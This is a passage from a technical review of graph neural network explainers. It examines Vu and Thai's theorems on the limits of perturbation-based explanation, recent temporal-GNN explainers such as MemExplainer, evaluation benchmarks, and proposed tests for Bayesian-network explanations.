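Explainers that remove edges would distinguish Route 2 from Route 4, because removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 reduces the output to 0 in Route 2 and changes nothing in Route 4. But edge removal can miss other things.

Take three nodes in a row, 1 – 2 – 3. One model reports at node 1 the largest reading seen at nodes 2 and 3. In the other model, node 3 has a high threshold and sends nothing, so node 1 reports only the largest reading from node 2. If node 2 reads 8 and node 3 reads 5, the outputs are:

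| Edge removed | Node 3 sends | Node 3 is silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 8 | 8 |

Node 3 sends a 5 to node 1, but the output is 8 because 8 is larger. Cutting node 3 off therefore doesn't change the output, so the explainer has no evidence that node 3 takes part in the calculation. Raising node 3's reading to 9 would show whether it does, because the output would rise to 9 in one model and stay at 8 in the other. The theorem therefore applies only to explainers that keep the features fixed.

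The construction contains an easily fixed error. To find the largest of three values (the two readings and the stored maximum), Vu and Thai add the values and the three differences between them, then divide by three. For 8, 5 and 0, this gives 29/3, or about 9.7, instead of 8. When node 3 is silent, the values are 8, 0 and 0 and the formula correctly gives 8, so the two models' outputs would differ after all. The network can avoid this error by comparing two values at a time, one pair in each layer.

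### Which node remembers

An explainer that alters features and removes edges would distinguish both pairs. For such an explainer, Vu and Thai build another pair that differs only in where the model stores information about the past.

The first model is the previous section's TGNN on three nodes in a row, in which node 1 stores node 3's largest reading. In the second, node 3 stores its own largest reading and sends it to node 1 at every step. If node 3's readings are 5 and then 3, both models output 5 at both steps, the first because node 1 has stored the 5 and the second because node 3 sends it again.

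Removing either edge doesn't distinguish the two models. Vu and Thai's TGNNs use one graph for the whole sequence, so an edge that the explainer removes is missing at every time step. Node 1 then never receives anything from node 3, and both models output 0. Therefore, no combination of altered readings up to $K$ and removed edges can show which node has the memory.

Anyone who wants to reproduce this pair should follow the written description, because the constants printed for the second model silence node 3 and the output would always be 0.

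### How far the theorems reach

Each theorem states that for any bound $K$ and any explainer of the given kind, there is a TGNN with a Transparent Model that the explainer can't determine. Vu and Thai build this TGNN after the bound is fixed, with thresholds at least that high. The theorems don't show that many TGNNs are like this, and in a given trained model the relevant thresholds may be low enough for an ordinary perturbation to exceed them. Vu and Thai reply that training can produce arbitrarily large thresholds, and that explainers often give large perturbations little weight to stay close to the original input. PGM-Explainer, however, weights all its samples equally.

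PGM-Explainer alters only features, so the theorem about the square applies to it directly. The theorem about memory applies too, because an explainer that can't distinguish two models using both kinds of perturbation can't distinguish them using only one.

The theorems about routes and about edge removal carry over to static GNNs. In the static versions, the task on the square is to copy node 3's reading to node 1, and the edge-removal task is to output the larger of two readings. The theorem about memory doesn't carry over, because its two models differ only in what they store, so without storage they have the same Transparent Model.

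Vu and Thai claim that the results for static GNNs apply to common architectures such as graph convolutional and graph attention networks, but the construction needs either a separate bias for each node or a fixed label among the node's input features. These architectures use the same weights and biases at every node, and nodes 2 and 4 have the same neighbours in the square. If their readings are equal, they will send equal messages, so one can't relay the value unless the other does too. If the construction uses labels, an explainer that also perturbs them might detect the difference. For example, if the label is the threshold itself, setting node 2's label to 10 would reduce the output to 0 in Route 2, where the label was 0, but would change nothing in Route 4, where it is already 10.

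### Experiments on a cycle and on traffic

The paper's experiments, published at the data-mining conference ICDM in 2023, test GNNExplainer but not PGM-Explainer. In an earlier version, Vu and Thai explain that GNNExplainer was the only black-box method that supported all three kinds of perturbation.

One experiment uses a cycle of six nodes, one of which is active. A two-layer GNN has to pass the activation to the nodes two steps away. Two layers can't pass it along the longer path around the cycle, so the correct explanation for a target node is the short path of two edges. The true positive rate is the share of the correct edges or nodes that the explainer finds, and the false positive rate is the share of the incorrect ones that it includes.

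| Method | Edges: true positives | Edges: false positives | Nodes: true positives | Nodes: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy edge removal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GNNExplainer, nodes only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer, nodes and edges | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Greedy edge removal ranks the edges by how much removing each one affects the prediction, and it finds the path every time. With node perturbation, GNNExplainer selects both correct edges but also half of the other four, as we would expect if it selected all four edges within two steps of the target on either side. When it perturbs nodes and edges together, it selects one correct edge and one incorrect edge on average, which is no better than choosing two of the four edges nearest the target at random.

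GNNExplainer clearly does badly here, but the theorem about routes doesn't explain why. In the square, node 3 can reach node 1 by two equally short routes, whereas in the six-node cycle only one route is short enough for two layers. An explainer could perturb each node separately, find that only the active one matters, and read the route off the graph, but GNNExplainer failed to use this information.

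In the earlier version of the work, Vu and Thai ran GNNExplainer on eight synthetic data sets with two architectures. For the graph convolutional network, perturbing both nodes and edges gave the most accurate explanations on every set. For the graph isomorphism network, perturbing only nodes was best on most sets, and perturbing only edges was worst on six of the eight. Perturbing only nodes also scored highest on three real citation networks. But an explainer that perturbs both can make every query that a node-only explainer can, so it never has less information. When it does worse, the cause must be how GNNExplainer searches for an explanation. These results give good reason to try more than one kind of perturbation, but they don't measure the limits that the theorems describe.

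The other ICDM experiments concern memory. On a six-node cycle, the models predict the largest signal seen so far at the opposite node. Vu and Thai combined separately trained layers into two TGNNs that always give the same output. One carries past information only through the source node, while the other uses the whole graph. They also built pairs with identical forecasts for traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles. Within each pair, the models differed in how many nodes carried information between steps and in the range and meaning of the stored values.

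Using layers trained on real data is more realistic than setting every constant by hand. However, because Vu and Thai combined the layers to make the outputs agree, the pairs don't support the paper's stronger statement that such failures "can occur frequently". To estimate how often they occur, someone would have to train many models independently, look for pairs whose forecasts nearly agree, and compare what the models in each pair store. Independently trained models will rarely agree exactly, and an explainer with enough queries might exploit the small differences.

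### Should models that behave alike get the same explanation?

Someone could accept all three proofs and still deny that they describe a failure. If two models give the same output for every input, a user who depends on those outputs has no reason to care how the models produce them. On this view, an explainer should give the same explanation for both models, because the differences between them are irrelevant. Shapley scores are always the same for two such models because they depend only on a model's outputs.

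Vu and Thai assume the opposite when they define a correct explanation as one that agrees with the model's internal messages. One argument for this definition is that knowing the mechanism lets us predict what happens under untested conditions. Suppose the link between nodes 1 and 2 fails for one time step, after node 3 has read 5. Node 1's forecast is still 5 if node 1 stores the maximum, but drops to 0 if node 3 stores it. An engineer who wants to protect the system against such failures needs to know which node stores the maximum.

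This example also weakens the opposition between behaviour and mechanism, because the two models behave differently once links can fail temporarily. They look alike only because the explainer removes edges for the whole sequence. Similarly, in the other theorems, removing an edge distinguishes Route 2 from Route 4, and changing a reading distinguishes the model in which node 3 sends from the one in which it stays silent. Each theorem therefore shows that one kind of query misses a difference that another kind could find, which should matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour.

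The objection is more convincing when a difference has no effect under any circumstances. For example, a model's nodes might send extra messages that every recipient multiplies by zero. Those messages can add arrows to the Transparent Model, but no perturbation of features or edges, at any time step, could affect a prediction through them. A user is better off with an explanation that leaves them out. A developer trying to shrink the model might still want to know about them, because they can be deleted safely.

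The right view therefore depends on the question. If a user asks which inputs a forecast depends on, the answer should be the same for two models with the same responses, and PGM-Explainer can in principle provide it. The same network does not show which routes messages took or where the model keeps its memory.

### Removing edges at single time steps

The proof about memory depends on removing an edge from the whole sequence. Vu and Thai suggest that removing it at only some time steps could separate the two models. If node 3 again reads 5 and then 3, the outputs at the second step are:

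| Edge removed | When | Node 1 stores the maximum | Node 3 stores the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 5 |
| Either edge | Both steps | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 2 | First step only | 3 | 5 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Second step only | 5 | 0 |
| Between 2 and 3 | First step only | 3 | 3 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Second step only | 5 | 0 |

Three of the four single-step removals distinguish the two models. Removing the edge between nodes 2 and 3 at the first step does not. In Vu and Thai's construction, node 3 stores its reading only after node 2 has sent it back, so this removal erases the memory in both models.

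Whether this remedy works with black-box access depends on the input format. An explainer can delete an edge from one snapshot if the model takes a separate graph for each step, as EvolveGCN does. If a traffic model uses one fixed road graph, the explainer can do this only if the user can run the model one step at a time and switch graphs between steps. Event-based TGNNs are the easiest case, because every interaction is a separate input with its own time stamp. *CoDy* (2024) describes an explainer for these models that needs only their inputs and predictions, and searches for past events whose absence would change the prediction.

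*GRExplainer* handles both snapshots and event streams. It arranges the nodes of each into a sequence, and a recurrent network then selects which edges between them to keep, so an edge can stay in one snapshot and disappear from another. For EvolveGCN on two Bitcoin data sets, masking the edges GRExplainer selected changed the predictions about as much as masking those GNNExplainer selected (0.620 against 0.624, and 0.890 against 0.875). GRExplainer did better on a set of Reddit graphs (0.068 against −0.072). The largest reported improvement, 35,440%, is so high because the baseline was only 0.005.

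GRExplainer leaves He and colleagues' Bayesian-network explainer out of its comparison because its implementation details were unavailable. So these results don't show whether choosing edges separately for each snapshot works better than fitting a Bayesian network to each one. The results also measure changes in output, and a model that stores the past in node 1 could match those changes as well as one that stores it in node 3.

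### Looking inside the model

A user who can see the models' hidden states can settle the question about memory without perturbing anything. After node 3 has read 5, the hidden states of nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 0 and 0 in one model and 0, 0 and 5 in the other. In a real TGNN, each hidden state is a long vector with no obvious meaning, so an explainer also has to work out which parts matter and where they came from.

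In *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for event-based models that keep a memory vector for each node. They object that earlier explainers hold the final memory fixed and so ignore how past events produced it. He and colleagues' explainer holds the hidden state fixed in the same way.

Their method, MemExplainer, starts with the model's raw score for a prediction and works backwards:

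1. It divides the score among the recent events around the target nodes and the memories of the nodes involved.
2. It divides each memory's share between the older memory and the event that last updated it.
3. It repeats this with the older memories, back to a chosen depth.
4. It selects a small set of events whose shares come closest to reproducing the predicted probability.

Liu and colleagues divide the shares in proportion to each part's contribution to the sum. Suppose an updated memory value is 75% of the old value, 0.4, plus 25% of new content, 0.8. The two parts are 0.3 and 0.2, so the old value gets 60% of the memory's share and the new content gets 40%. The new content's share then passes to the event and the memories that helped form that content. Each division preserves the total, so the shares add up to the raw score.

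Partway through this process, the method has a score for each node's memory. The theorem about memory shows that perturbing the input cannot reveal this kind of information. But the final explanation leaves these scores out because it lists only events. The division rule also gives no share to the gates that set the 75% and 25%, so an event that made the model keep an old memory, without adding any content of its own, could look unimportant.

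On nine data sets, MemExplainer reproduced the original predictions better than four other explainers, including GNNExplainer and two designed for temporal models. Its lead over the second-best method was statistically significant in about three quarters of the comparisons. Tracing further back didn't always help. On two data sets the results improved and then got worse with depth, and on two others shallow tracing worked better. The number of branches can double with each level, but explaining a prediction took at most six seconds at a depth of ten. The tests measured whether the selected events reproduce the model's output, so they are only indirect evidence that the method traces the memory correctly.

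*DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026) combines internal access with perturbation at single time steps. It applies to models that first turn each snapshot into one vector and then process the sequence of vectors. To find the important snapshots, it replaces the vector for a time step with the average over the data set and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. To find the important edges, it places the snapshots side by side as one large static graph, with no edges between time steps, and runs a static explainer on it. A user can learn that the snapshot at 8:00 mattered to a later forecast, but not which road's memory carried its influence forward.

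*Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* presents another recent method, which looks for subgraphs responsible for an output by combining their structural influence with a decay over time. The decay is plausible for many models, because old events often matter less than new ones. A model that reports the largest reading so far is an exception, since a reading of 5 matters just as much after a hundred smaller readings.

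These recent methods list events or draw subgraphs rather than return a Bayesian network, so they can identify an event at 7:45 as important without showing that it matters only in combination with another at 8:00.

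## Testing whether the explanation is right

The proofs about perturbation show what can go wrong in specially built models, but users will also want to know how often PGM-Explainer is right about ordinary ones. Vu and Thai did not know directly what the GNNs in their experiments had relied on, so they compared the explanations with a substitute for that knowledge.

### Accuracy on planted motifs

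In the six synthetic data sets, the GNN predicts a node's role in a planted motif, such as the top of a house, so Vu and Thai treated the nodes of the motif as the correct explanation. For every motif node, they had each explainer explain the prediction by returning as many nodes as the motif contains. Accuracy is the share of returned nodes that belong to the motif.

| Data set and motif | SHAP | GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer |
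|---|---|---|---|
| 1: house | 0.947 | 0.925 / 0.729 | 0.965 |
| 2: house | 0.741 | 0.836 / 0.750 | 0.926 |
| 3: grid | 0.872 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| 4: cycle | 0.884 | 0.948 / 0.862 | 0.954 |
| 5: grid | 0.641 | 0.875 / 0.842 | 0.878 |
| 6: bottle | 0.741 | 0.612 | 0.953 |

Where GNNExplainer has two figures, the first comes from its original paper and the second from Vu and Thai's run of the released code. They suspect they didn't have the original tuning parameters. The choice of figure matters on sets 4 and 5, where PGM-Explainer leads the published figures by only 0.006 and 0.003. Vu and Thai give no error margins, so these two comparisons are best treated as ties.

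The lead is much larger on set 6, where some roles depend on several nodes in combination. Vu and Thai present this result as evidence that an explainer has to capture non-linear behaviour. But accuracy here only measures which nodes an explainer lists, and additive scores can identify the right inputs without showing how those inputs combine. Non-linearity alone therefore doesn't explain why SHAP missed so many nodes, and part of the gap may come from how Vu and Thai adapted SHAP to GNNs.

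The table also lacks a simple baseline, such as an "explainer" that never queries the GNN and lists the four nodes closest to the target, breaking ties at random. If a single edge joins each house to the base graph at a bottom corner, this rule finds the other four nodes of the house when the target is the roof. It does worse for targets near that corner, where nodes of the base graph are just as close. If the base-graph node on that edge has ten other neighbours, the rule's average accuracy over the five nodes of the house is about 85%. The random edges in the actual data sets would lower this somewhat. PGM-Explainer's 0.965 on set 1 is still better, but a program could get much of that score without using the model.

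### Does the GNN use the motif?

Faber and colleagues argued in 2021 that a trained model need not use the planted motif. The person who builds the data set decides which nodes determine the label, but training only rewards the GNN for getting the label right. If the GNN finds an easier clue, an explainer that correctly reports that clue will get a lower score. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, also questions whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

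*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the complete house motif leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so does a square or a triangle alone. Suppose a GNN recognises the roof node from the triangle. An explainer that names the triangle's other two nodes has found everything the GNN needed. But if it must return four nodes and takes the remaining two from outside the house, its accuracy is only 50%. An explainer that lists the whole house gets 100%, although two of its nodes were unnecessary.

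Vu and Thai likewise noticed that on some sets the GNN could determine a node's role without the whole motif, so they also let PGM-Explainer drop nodes that failed its dependence tests. Its precision was then 0.942 on set 3, 0.968 on set 4 and 0.892 on set 5, slightly above the accuracies in the table. This score is fairer to short explanations, but it still counts any node of the motif as correct.

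Another problem is that the GNN can make mistakes. The one trained on set 2 was 85.4% accurate, so it got about one in seven test predictions wrong. When it assigns the wrong role to a node, there is little reason to assume that it used the motif properly, and the explanation may have to include nodes outside the motif.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes finding the most compact motif that reliably produces the prediction in the particular GNN, and using that as the ground truth. This is an improvement because the ground truth then depends on the model. But one compact motif can still be incomplete. If the GNN can use either the triangle or the square, damaging only one of them may leave the prediction unchanged. The same happens in the toy model, where the prediction flips if the explainer perturbs A, or both B and C, but not if it perturbs B alone. Unlike a single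 list of correct nodes, a Bayesian network can represent this kind of backup.

Other researchers have tried to improve the data instead. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs with known explanations, which aims to avoid the known pitfalls of such tests. *GraphFramEx* (2022) argues that synthetic data sets are too simple to support broad conclusions. The most reliable ground truth comes from a model with a hand-written calculation, as in Vu and Thai's proofs, though such a model may behave quite differently from a trained one.

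There is some evidence that the planted motifs are a reasonable guide. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also scores explanations by their effect on the model: whether the selected part is enough to produce the prediction, and whether removing it changes the prediction. On three data sets with known explanations, these scores had a strong positive rank correlation with the explanations' accuracy. So an explainer that is much better than another at finding planted motifs is probably also better at finding what affects the model. This supports PGM-Explainer's large lead on set 6 more than its tiny leads on sets 4 and 5.

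### Bitcoin accounts and handwritten digits

The Bitcoin data have no planted motifs. Traders rate each other from −10 to +10, and the GNN labels each account as trustworthy or not. Vu and Thai don't know which raters the GNN relied on, so they count an account in the explanation as wrong if it didn't rate the target or rated it negatively. Precision is the share of accounts in the explanation not counted as wrong.

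| Explainer | Alpha, top 3 | Alpha, top 5 | OTC, top 3 | OTC, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.537 | 0.465 | 0.607 | 0.566 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.307 | 0.385 | 0.312 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.833 | 0.808 |

On Bitcoin-Alpha, about 2.6 of PGM-Explainer's top three accounts count as acceptable, compared with 1.6 for SHAP and 1.1 for GNNExplainer. These are the largest differences in any of Vu and Thai's experiments, but the rule for deciding which accounts are acceptable is a poor test of whether an explanation is right. It accepts any account that rated the target positively, so a program could get a perfect score by listing such accounts without querying the GNN. It rejects traders who rated the target −10, even though their ratings may be why the GNN classified the target as untrustworthy. It also rejects accounts two steps away, although the GNN has three layers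 and can use them.

Vu and Thai evaluated the explanations for the digits with a user study. They randomly chose 48 graphs that the GNN had classified correctly and highlighted the nodes selected by PGM-Explainer, SHAP and a simple gradient method. Ten users scored each explanation from 0 to 10 by how important they thought the highlighted nodes were to the GNN's prediction. PGM-Explainer scored much higher than the other two. The study left out GNNExplainer because it requires fractional edge weights, which this GNN doesn't accept.

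The users could see whether the highlighted nodes lay on a meaningful part of the digit, but not whether the GNN had used them. If a GNN recognised sevens by an empty corner of the image, a correct explanation would highlight that corner and probably get a low score. Vu and Thai rightly conclude only that the selected nodes are more intuitive and "might be more important" to the prediction. They could have tested the nodes' importance by perturbing them and seeing whether the prediction changed.

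### Independent comparisons

*Zorro* (2021) describes two of the alternatives available to researchers who distrust planted motifs, and each alternative makes its own assumptions. An evaluator can measure how an explanation relates to the model's behaviour on real graphs, or can remove parts of the data and retrain the model. However, retraining produces a new model. If it does well on the selected parts alone, those parts contain useful information, but the original model may have used something else.

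At least two independent comparisons include PGM-Explainer. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) evaluates nine methods on nine real data sets for faithfulness, stability and fairness, with random selections as baselines. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses two synthetic data sets, three molecular ones and a set of digit graphs, with two GNN architectures. It compares the explainers with random edge weights, the known explanation where one exists, and an inverted version of it that gives the highest weights to the wrong edges. The inverted version is useful because a measure that can't rank it below the true explanation isn't measuring correctness. Both comparisons score selected features or edges, so they don't test PGM-Explainer's arrows and probability tables.

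Newer benchmarks leave out PGM-Explainer. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *GNNX-BENCH*, classified it as a surrogate method and studied perturbation-based explainers instead. They found that no method was best on every data set and that all became unstable on noisy data. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, required every explainer to score both features and edges and to handle both regression and classification, which left eight methods. PGM-Explainer selects nodes, so it would not have met the first requirement without modification.

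Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations. Their main test, pertinence, removes or replaces parts of the input in the order of importance that the explainer gives. It then counts how often this lowers the model's output more than doing the same in a random order. A random ranking should score about 0.5, though ties count against the explainer and can push a score lower. Their results for node classification include:

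| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Edge stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 3.36 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the model's output with respect to it. It matched or beat the more complex methods on most measures, but it needs gradients, so it can't be used with only black-box access. GNNExplainer's edge scores were barely better than random, even though it does fairly well on planted motifs. The two results come from different data sets, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely on motif accuracy alone.

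### Stability and running time

Stability in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark means that an explainer gives the same answer when someone runs it twice on the same prediction. Gradient methods always do. PGM-Explainer may not, because chance can decide whether B or C enters the network when the table is small. Suppose one run returns A and B and the next returns A and C. Kosan and colleagues divide the number of shared elements by the number that appear in either explanation, which gives one third here. Nerini and colleagues scale each list of scores $a_i$ to length one and calculate

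$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat a_1-\hat a_2\rVert_2.$$

With equal scores for the selected inputs, this gives 0.5. Two explanations that disagree completely, with no inputs in common, would still get 0.29 rather than zero.

Vu and Thai don't report running times, but we can estimate them roughly. The gradient methods in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark take about 0.01 seconds because they need only one call to the model. At 0.01 seconds per call, the 800 queries that PGM-Explainer uses for most of the synthetic sets would take 8 seconds, and the 4,000 for set 5 would take 40, not counting the time to run tests and learn a network. The 22 minutes that He and colleagues needed for a day of 96 traffic networks, with 1,000 queries each, is about 14 seconds per network. Running many queries in parallel would reduce the time, and in node classification one table can serve several targets, but PGM-Explainer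 is still likely to be hundreds of times slower than a gradient method.

### Why a good list of nodes isn't enough

Tests that delete or keep parts of the input don't need a planted truth, but they can't check how the parts combine. Kosan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone, and necessary if removing the explanation changes the prediction. In the toy model, we can test sufficiency by perturbing every input outside the explanation, and necessity by perturbing every input inside it:

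| Explanation | Perturb everything else | Perturb the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prediction flips | Prediction flips | Necessary, not sufficient |
| A and B | Prediction stays | Prediction flips | Necessary and sufficient |
| A, B and C | Prediction stays | Prediction flips | Necessary and sufficient |

The explanation with A and B passes both tests because changing C cannot flip the prediction while B stays the same. It is also smaller than the complete explanation, so it would score higher on a benchmark that rewards compactness. But C matters exactly as much as B, and a reader of the shorter explanation would not learn that the two work together.

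*BAGEL* describes a more thorough measure called RDT-fidelity, which keeps the explanation fixed and averages the model's behaviour over random values of everything else. It would give a lower score to the explanation that contains only A, because the random values sometimes change both B and C. But it would also give a perfect score to the explanation that contains A and B, since no setting of C and D can change the prediction while A and B stay fixed.

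Nerini and colleagues' measure of compactness stops even earlier. It counts how many inputs must be changed, in order of importance, before the prediction changes. If an explanation ranks A first, changing A is enough to change the prediction, so the test ends before it reaches B and C. These measures are useful for comparing lists of inputs, but they can't show whether a Bayesian network was worth learning.

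### A test for the network

A direct test would treat the network as a set of predictions about what the explained model will do. It needs new queries, because the explainer has already used the old ones to choose the variables, arrows and probabilities:

1. Query the explained model about 1,000 more times, using the same perturbation probability and replacement values.
2. For each new row, tell the network only which inputs were perturbed, and calculate its probability that the prediction flips.
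3. Measure how much probability it gave to what actually happened, and check whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies.
4. Score a network without arrows and an additive model on the same rows.
5. Resample the original table many times, repeat the whole learning procedure, and count how often each arrow returns.

A suitable score for the third step is the average log-likelihood. With $\mathbf{s}_i$ as the perturbations in new row $i$, $t_i$ as the outcome and $m$ as the number of new rows, it is

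$$L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_{\mathcal{B}}(t_i\mid \mathbf{s}_i).$$

A perfect log-likelihood is 0, and anything worse is negative. If an event occurs that the network gave zero probability, the log-likelihood is negative infinity, so the probability tables need smoothing, for example by adding one to each count. If three rows in the original table have a certain combination and the prediction flipped in all three, the smoothed probability of a flip is 4/5 rather than 1.

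We can calculate the expected scores for the toy model with a perturbation probability of 0.2, assuming enough data to estimate every probability accurately. The squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

| Model of the responses | Log-likelihood per row | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | −0.542 | 0.178 |
| Arrow from A | −0.134 | 0.031 |
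| Arrows from A and B | −0.080 | 0.026 |
| Linear additive model | Undefined | 0.023 |
| Arrows from A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

The linear model has no log-likelihood because it predicts a probability of −0.024 when the explainer perturbs nothing, but it has a smaller squared error than the network that misses C. When a Bayesian network predicts less accurately than a weighted list of inputs, the user would be better off with the list. It is a more serious failure when a network fits the table it was learned from but does worse on new rows than the network without arrows, because its arrows then describe chance patterns in the original queries.

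The network should receive only the perturbations as input, not the responses of other nodes. For example, suppose the predictions of three nodes u, v and w all change exactly when the explainer perturbs v. A network with a wrong arrow from u to w can still predict w perfectly if its input includes whether u's prediction changed. If its input includes only whether the explainer perturbed u, its log-likelihood is −0.500 at a perturbation probability of 0.2, no better than that of a network without arrows. The correct network, with an arrow from v to w, has a log-likelihood of 0.

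### Calibration at two perturbation rates

A calibration check groups the new rows by the network's predicted probability of a flip, then compares that probability with the share of rows in each group where the model's prediction flipped. The network that misses C predicts a 20% chance of a flip when the explainer perturbed B but not A. A new table of 1,000 rows would contain about 160 such rows. If the 20% is correct, about 32 of them would flip, and any count from 22 to 42 would be within the normal range of chance.

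So the incomplete network passes the calibration test. A network without any arrows passes too, since it always predicts a 23.2% chance of a flip and the prediction flips in 23.2% of rows. Calibration alone is therefore a weak test. It is much more informative if the evaluator repeats the queries at a different perturbation probability without refitting the network.

At a probability of one half, the explainer perturbs C in half of the rows where it perturbs B but not A. The prediction now flips in 50% of these rows, while the incomplete network still predicts 20%. Among 1,000 new rows, about 250 would be of this kind, with about 125 flips instead of the predicted 50. The complete network remains correct because A, B and C determine the outcome whatever the perturbation probability. A large change like this suggests that the network lacks an input or, with a real GNN, that heavier perturbation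 has produced inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Testing a smaller change in the probability would help to distinguish these two causes.

### How often each arrow returns

Resampling means drawing rows at random, with replacement, from the original table to make a new one of the same length. The evaluator then repeats variable selection and network learning, since either step can lose an input. If B and C each appear in about half of the resulting networks but rarely together, the table is probably too small to support both, and the user should collect more queries. If two variables stay connected but the arrow between them changes direction, the data don't determine its direction.

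The percentages can mislead because resampling repeats rows, which exaggerates chance patterns. A pairwise test at the 5% level passes an irrelevant input in 5% of fresh tables but, on average, in about 17% of resampled ones. An irrelevant input that only just passed in the original table will pass again in about half of the resampled ones, so an arrow that returns half of the time is weak evidence. B would pass in more than 99% of resamples of the earlier 1,000-row table.

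A wrong arrow can also appear in every run if the program's choice between u and v depends on the order in which it stores them. Shuffling the columns before each run would reveal this, because the program would then choose u in some runs and v in others.

### When an additive model does just as well

The choice of additive baseline can change the result. When the explainer perturbs B and C but not A, the prediction always flips, but the linear model in the table predicts a flip probability of only about 0.30. Logistic regression adds up scores and then converts the total into a probability. If A scores 20, B and C score 10 each, and the prediction flips when the total exceeds 15, logistic regression reproduces the toy model exactly, without any term for B and C together.

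The Bayesian network then has no advantage in accuracy, and its only possible advantage is that people may find its probability table easier to read than a threshold on a sum. But an additive score can't reproduce a model whose prediction flips when the explainer perturbs A and B together, or C and D together, but not A and C, or B and D. The score would have to put A + B and C + D above the threshold and A + C and B + D below it, which is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to A + B + C + D. For such a model, a clear lead over logistic regression on new rows would be evidence that the network has captured a combination that additive scores miss.

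A small network also allows a quick check. If the prediction has three parents, the evaluator can try all eight combinations of perturbed and unperturbed parents while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. This takes eight queries if the model is deterministic and the replacement values are fixed. If the network implies that B and C flip the prediction only together, perturbing either one alone should leave the prediction unchanged, and perturbing both should flip it. The check can expose a false claim about a combination in well under a second, but it doesn't replace the larger test because it can't reveal an input that the network left out.
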